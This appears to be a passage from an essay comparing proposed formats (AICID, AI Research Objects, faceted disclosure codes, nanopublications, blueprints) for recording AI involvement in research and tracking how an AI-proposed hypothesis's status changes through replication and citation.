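Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, propose an identifier for AI systems equivalent to the ORCID iD for researchers. An AICID record contains the system's name and type, its underlying model and version, its human operator, and its published works. The operator has to log in with an ORCID iD, so that somebody is answerable if the system fabricates data. Journals would pass the identifier to Crossref and similar services, through which it would reach the citation indexes.

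AICID identifies AI systems that are listed as authors, but most publishers don't allow AI authors. The biologist who got her idea about protein X from a chatbot would be the paper's only author, and the chatbot's identifier would not appear anywhere. Vidal and Monperrus also say publishers could use the identifier to reject AI-authored manuscripts automatically, which gives operators a good reason to leave it off.

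The operator decides whether a new model needs a new identifier. If one AICID covers three generations of a model, its track record will be weak evidence about the latest one. The link to a human is also only as reliable as ORCID's checks, and some systems meant for people have already registered AI identities.

### Records attached to a paper

*Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors document their AI use in a package of files that accompanies the paper, as they would data or code. This "AI Research Object" contains the model's name, version and settings, the prompts and outputs, and a record of what the authors changed. A one-page card summarizes the package for readers.

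In their only demonstration, a small Llama model drafted a literature review from notes that people had written after reading the papers. The prompt told it to cite only those papers and to mark any unsupported statement "[NEEDS HUMAN CHECK]". The model puts that tag in the sentence as it writes, and a similar tag could mark untested hypotheses. Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers find such packages useful. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, AI use is spread across tools. If the biologist got her idea in one app and drafted the paper in another, the package might contain only the drafting.

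*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) proposes codes that authors can attach to a document, section or paragraph. The core version has three scales: Form (how much the wording changed after a first draft), Generation (how the text came about) and Evaluation (how thoroughly anyone reviewed it). An extended version adds Intent (why the author used AI), Control (who directed the work) and Traceability (whether anyone could reconstruct it). Xexéo's own article is coded F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2. A reader with the key can tell that it came from a long conversation with an AI system, which also helped with the ideas, and that a human reviewed all of it.

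The core version can fail to record that an idea came from AI, which is what matters for speculation. If the biologist puts the chatbot's idea into her own words, her paragraph could be F0, G0, E3, meaning unedited, written by a human and fully reviewed. Only I4, the Intent level for help with ideas, would reveal the chatbot, and Intent is optional. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery has made the opposite choice. It no longer requires authors to disclose that they used AI to write, but they must describe any use in the research itself. The Evaluation scale is also easy to misread, because a carefully proofread guess gets a high score even if no experiment has tested it.

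The six scales allow 18,750 combinations, and Xexéo warns that they will give a false impression of precision if authors can't reliably distinguish neighboring levels. But Xexéo also cites DAISY, a disclosure form that its developers evaluated with authors, as evidence that structured forms can make disclosures more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable.

*Beyond 'We Used ChatGPT'* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) proposes an AI Provenance Passport that would record similar information, with less detail for harmless uses and more for risky ones. It would list which system the authors used, for what task, what data they gave it, what they did with the output, who verified it, and which privacy and reproducibility safeguards applied. Readers would get a short summary, databases would get structured data, and only auditors would see the underlying evidence. Reviewers and editors would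 also fill out passports for their own AI use.

### Records for a single claim

A nanopublication is a small data file with three parts: a single claim, its provenance, and publication details such as the creator and the date. Software reads the claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "protein X", "drives" and "disease Y".

*Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of the format in a journal special issue, where 18 authors turned 15 published claims into nanopublications. Each claim had to fit a template with slots for context, subject, qualifier, relation and object. One of the resulting claims was "in humans, STX1B mutations frequently co-occur with epilepsy". The editors accepted all 15, and most authors didn't find the process very difficult. But the organizers had invited only people with experience of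 this kind of technology, and still held 24 guidance sessions. The claims used 44 terms, 26 of which were new and had to be defined.

The template has no obvious place for the word "may". Its qualifiers, such as "generally" and "frequently", mostly describe how often a relation holds, not how sure anyone is that it does. An author who enters the hypothesis about protein X without adding a claim status elsewhere would be recording it as fact.

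*A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) describes the current nanopublication network. Software calculates each record's identifier from its content, so nobody can alter the record and keep the same identifier. Whoever publishes a record signs it with a cryptographic key. Bots have their own keys, as explained in *How can nanopublications be created and authenticated automatically?* (2026) by Knowledge Pixels, the company behind much of the software. A separate record links each bot to its owner. Knowledge Pixels already lets coding agents such as Claude Code publish in their own name.

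The nanopublication network is small. In May 2026 one of its servers held 79,672 nanopublications, 30,089 of them signed by a single bot. By August another server, Nanopub Registry, listed 87,631. Kuhn (2026), who helped develop the format, called the system "stable, but still early stage" in April. Pensoft's *FAIRer knowledge with AI-friendly nanopublications at Biodiversity Data Journal* describes how the publisher has built nanopublications into one journal's workflow.

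Ma's "blueprints" focus on what supports each step of an argument. Each is a diagram whose boxes contain claims, evidence, assumptions or risks, and whose arrows show which boxes support or contradict others. The author marks each claim as draft, stated or supported, and each piece of evidence as missing, cited or verified. If the biologist marked "protein X drives disease Y" as supported with no arrow leading to it, the software would warn her that she was treating an assumption as a claim.

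That warning would flag speculation regardless of who or what proposed it, but an arrow from irrelevant evidence would turn the warning off. A claim's status is only the author's opinion, which reviewers can challenge by attaching a risk to the claim. The standard format has no field for who or what proposed a claim, and no status for a refuted one, although users can add statuses. Ma has not yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers time.

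| Format | Who enters the information | Can software read it? | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICID | The AI system's operator | Yes | Early prototype |
| AI Research Object | Logging software and the authors | Yes | One demonstration |
| Faceted vocabulary | The authors | Yes, as short codes | On the article that proposed it |
| AI Provenance Passport | Authors, reviewers, editors and publishers | Planned | Not tried |
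| Nanopublication | Any person or bot with a signing key | Yes | Public network and a 15-claim journal study |
| Blueprint | The authors or their AI agents, with comments from reviewers | Yes | Working prototype |

### The protein X hypothesis as a record

None of these formats has a built-in way to record an AI-generated hypothesis, but their parts can be combined to make one. All the details below are invented.

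| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | PX-1 |
| Claim | Protein X drives disease Y |
| Proposed by | Model M, version 4.1 |
| Chosen by | The biologist, with her ORCID iD, from ten suggestions |
| Sources | Two papers that the model retrieved, and the biologist's measurements from 40 patients |
| Claim status | Proposed |
| Date | 10 February 2026 |
| Test | Link to a registered plan for blocking protein X in mice |
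| Chat log | Private, with a fingerprint of the file on deposit |
| Signed by | The biologist |

The format includes the number of suggestions because readers should interpret a hypothesis picked from ten differently from one picked from 10,000. The claim omits "may" because the status field expresses the uncertainty, but anyone who copies only the claim will leave out that uncertainty. It would be safer to keep "may" in the claim until somebody has tested it.

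*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that gives every hypothesis a probability and a log of events. The agent can change a hypothesis's status to supported only if its probability is at least 80%, and to refuted only if it is at most 20%.

Suppose the biologist starts at 20% and each experiment has the same error rates as in the earlier publication-bias example. A positive result then multiplies the odds by 16, and a negative one divides them by 4.75.

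| Record | What happened | Probability | Claim status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX-1 | Model M proposed the claim | 20% | Proposed |
| PX-2 | The first experiment found an effect | 80% | Supported |
| PX-3 | A replication found none | 46% | Disputed |
| PX-4 | A second replication found none | 15% | Refuted |

One failed replication removes the "supported" label without refuting the claim. "Disputed" is added here because 46% is between the two thresholds. Wikidata, a large public database of facts, already has disputed and deprecated statements, but according to *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), the meaning of such distinctions is only partly formalized. PX-3 should therefore link to both experiments, so readers don't have to guess what "disputed" means. The links matter more than the probability, which depends on a personal starting estimate. Someone who started at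 50% would still be at 77% after the failed replication.

### How a citing paper could inherit the change

Nobody can edit a nanopublication, so PX-3 has to be a new record that names PX-2 as the one it replaces. The network's servers then flag the old record as invalid but keep it available. A real record, Kuhn and Balseiro (2026), in *Nano Session #31*, has a "supersedes" field for this next to its creators, date and license.

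The link runs only from the new record to the old one, because PX-3 didn't exist when the biologist signed PX-2. A reader who opens a saved copy of PX-2 will still see "supported" unless their software checks a server for a replacement.

Another research group that builds on the claim would have to cite the record's identifier as well as the paper. The journal's website could then look up the claim's current status whenever somebody opens the article and display it beside the sentence, though a downloaded PDF would still show the old status.

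If the group publishes its own claim as a nanopublication, it should also record that the claim derives from PX-2. The nanopub Python software has an option for this, described in *Setting publication info and provenance*. When PX-3 appears, a program could flag every claim derived from PX-2 for review. The program shouldn't automatically mark those claims as disputed, because some may have evidence of their own.

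An AI tool would have to look up the record each time it answers, since what the model learned in training may be out of date. It should follow the derivation links back to PX-1, so that it doesn't count two papers and a database entry based on one guess as three sources. Ordinary code should then insert the status into the answer, as Tay recommends for retractions.

None of this helps if the wording changes and the link stays. For example, the second group might write "protein X causes disease Y in all patients" and cite PX-2. The sentence would then carry a "supported" label that was given to a narrower claim. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mismatch "silent epistemic promotion" in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*. Their protocol requires six checks on the exact version an author wants to publish, and passing one can't make up for failing another.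 Any change of meaning requires new approval. They have tested the rules on computer models and constructed cases, but not at a journal.

### Labor, false entries and secrets

An author who rated 60 paragraphs on all six of Xexéo's scales would make 360 judgments. Recording only the untested hypotheses would take much less work, since most papers probably contain just a few. Even then, the author would be doing work that mostly benefits other people. AI agents could fill out the records, and Ma's prototype already lets them edit blueprints. But the software should log an idea's sources as it works instead of asking the model for them afterwards.

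A signature proves who published a record but not that its contents are true. Mohiyeddini concedes that provenance can't prevent deliberate misconduct. Automatic checks of claim status could also fail badly. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which a checker in production accepted 291 of 302 answers that were labeled unsupported. A simpler method accepted only 41, but it also rejected more good answers.

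The format also needs a rule for who may change a claim's status. If only the biologist can replace PX-2, she may never record the failed replication. If anyone can, a competitor could mark her claim as refuted without good evidence. A reasonable compromise would let anyone attach a signed test result and show readers both that result and the status the biologist assigned.

Paper mills could flood an open network with records. The nanopublication network tries to prevent this by giving a starting group of trusted users a fixed amount of trust, which they pass on by endorsing others. Someone who endorses 500 fake accounts only divides the same share among them. But every trusted account gets a minimum publishing quota, so the 500 accounts could still publish a lot. The network's developers have not yet tested this system against deliberate attacks.

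Prompts may contain patient data or an idea that somebody hopes to patent, as Penadés and Costa did with their phage discovery, so Binkyte and colleagues suggest depositing a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. If a biologist later shows her chat log to an auditor, a matching hash proves that she hasn't changed the file since the deposit, but not that the log was complete, because she could have deleted the awkward parts beforehand. Binkyte and colleagues also suggest different levels of access, so that a reviewer might see only the settings and hashes while a trusted auditor gets a redacted log.

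Mixed authorship is harder to record. "Proposed by Model M, chosen by the biologist" works for a single question and answer, but not for an idea that she and the model developed together over several weeks. Xexéo's Control scale has a level for guided collaboration, and an entry such as "developed jointly" would be more honest than a forced choice between the two. Readers could still see that an AI system was involved and which version.

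All these formats depend on indexes to copy the new fields. Major indexes still disagree about which papers journals have retracted, although recording a retraction requires only one mark per paper. Dougherty and Kiesler know of no widely accepted standard for machine-readable records of AI use in submission systems. They suggest that one journal or conference run a pilot and publish the results so that others can repeat it. Such a pilot could include a few hundred hypotheses, and two years later its organizers could check how many changes in the hypotheses' status had reached the papers that cite those hypotheses.
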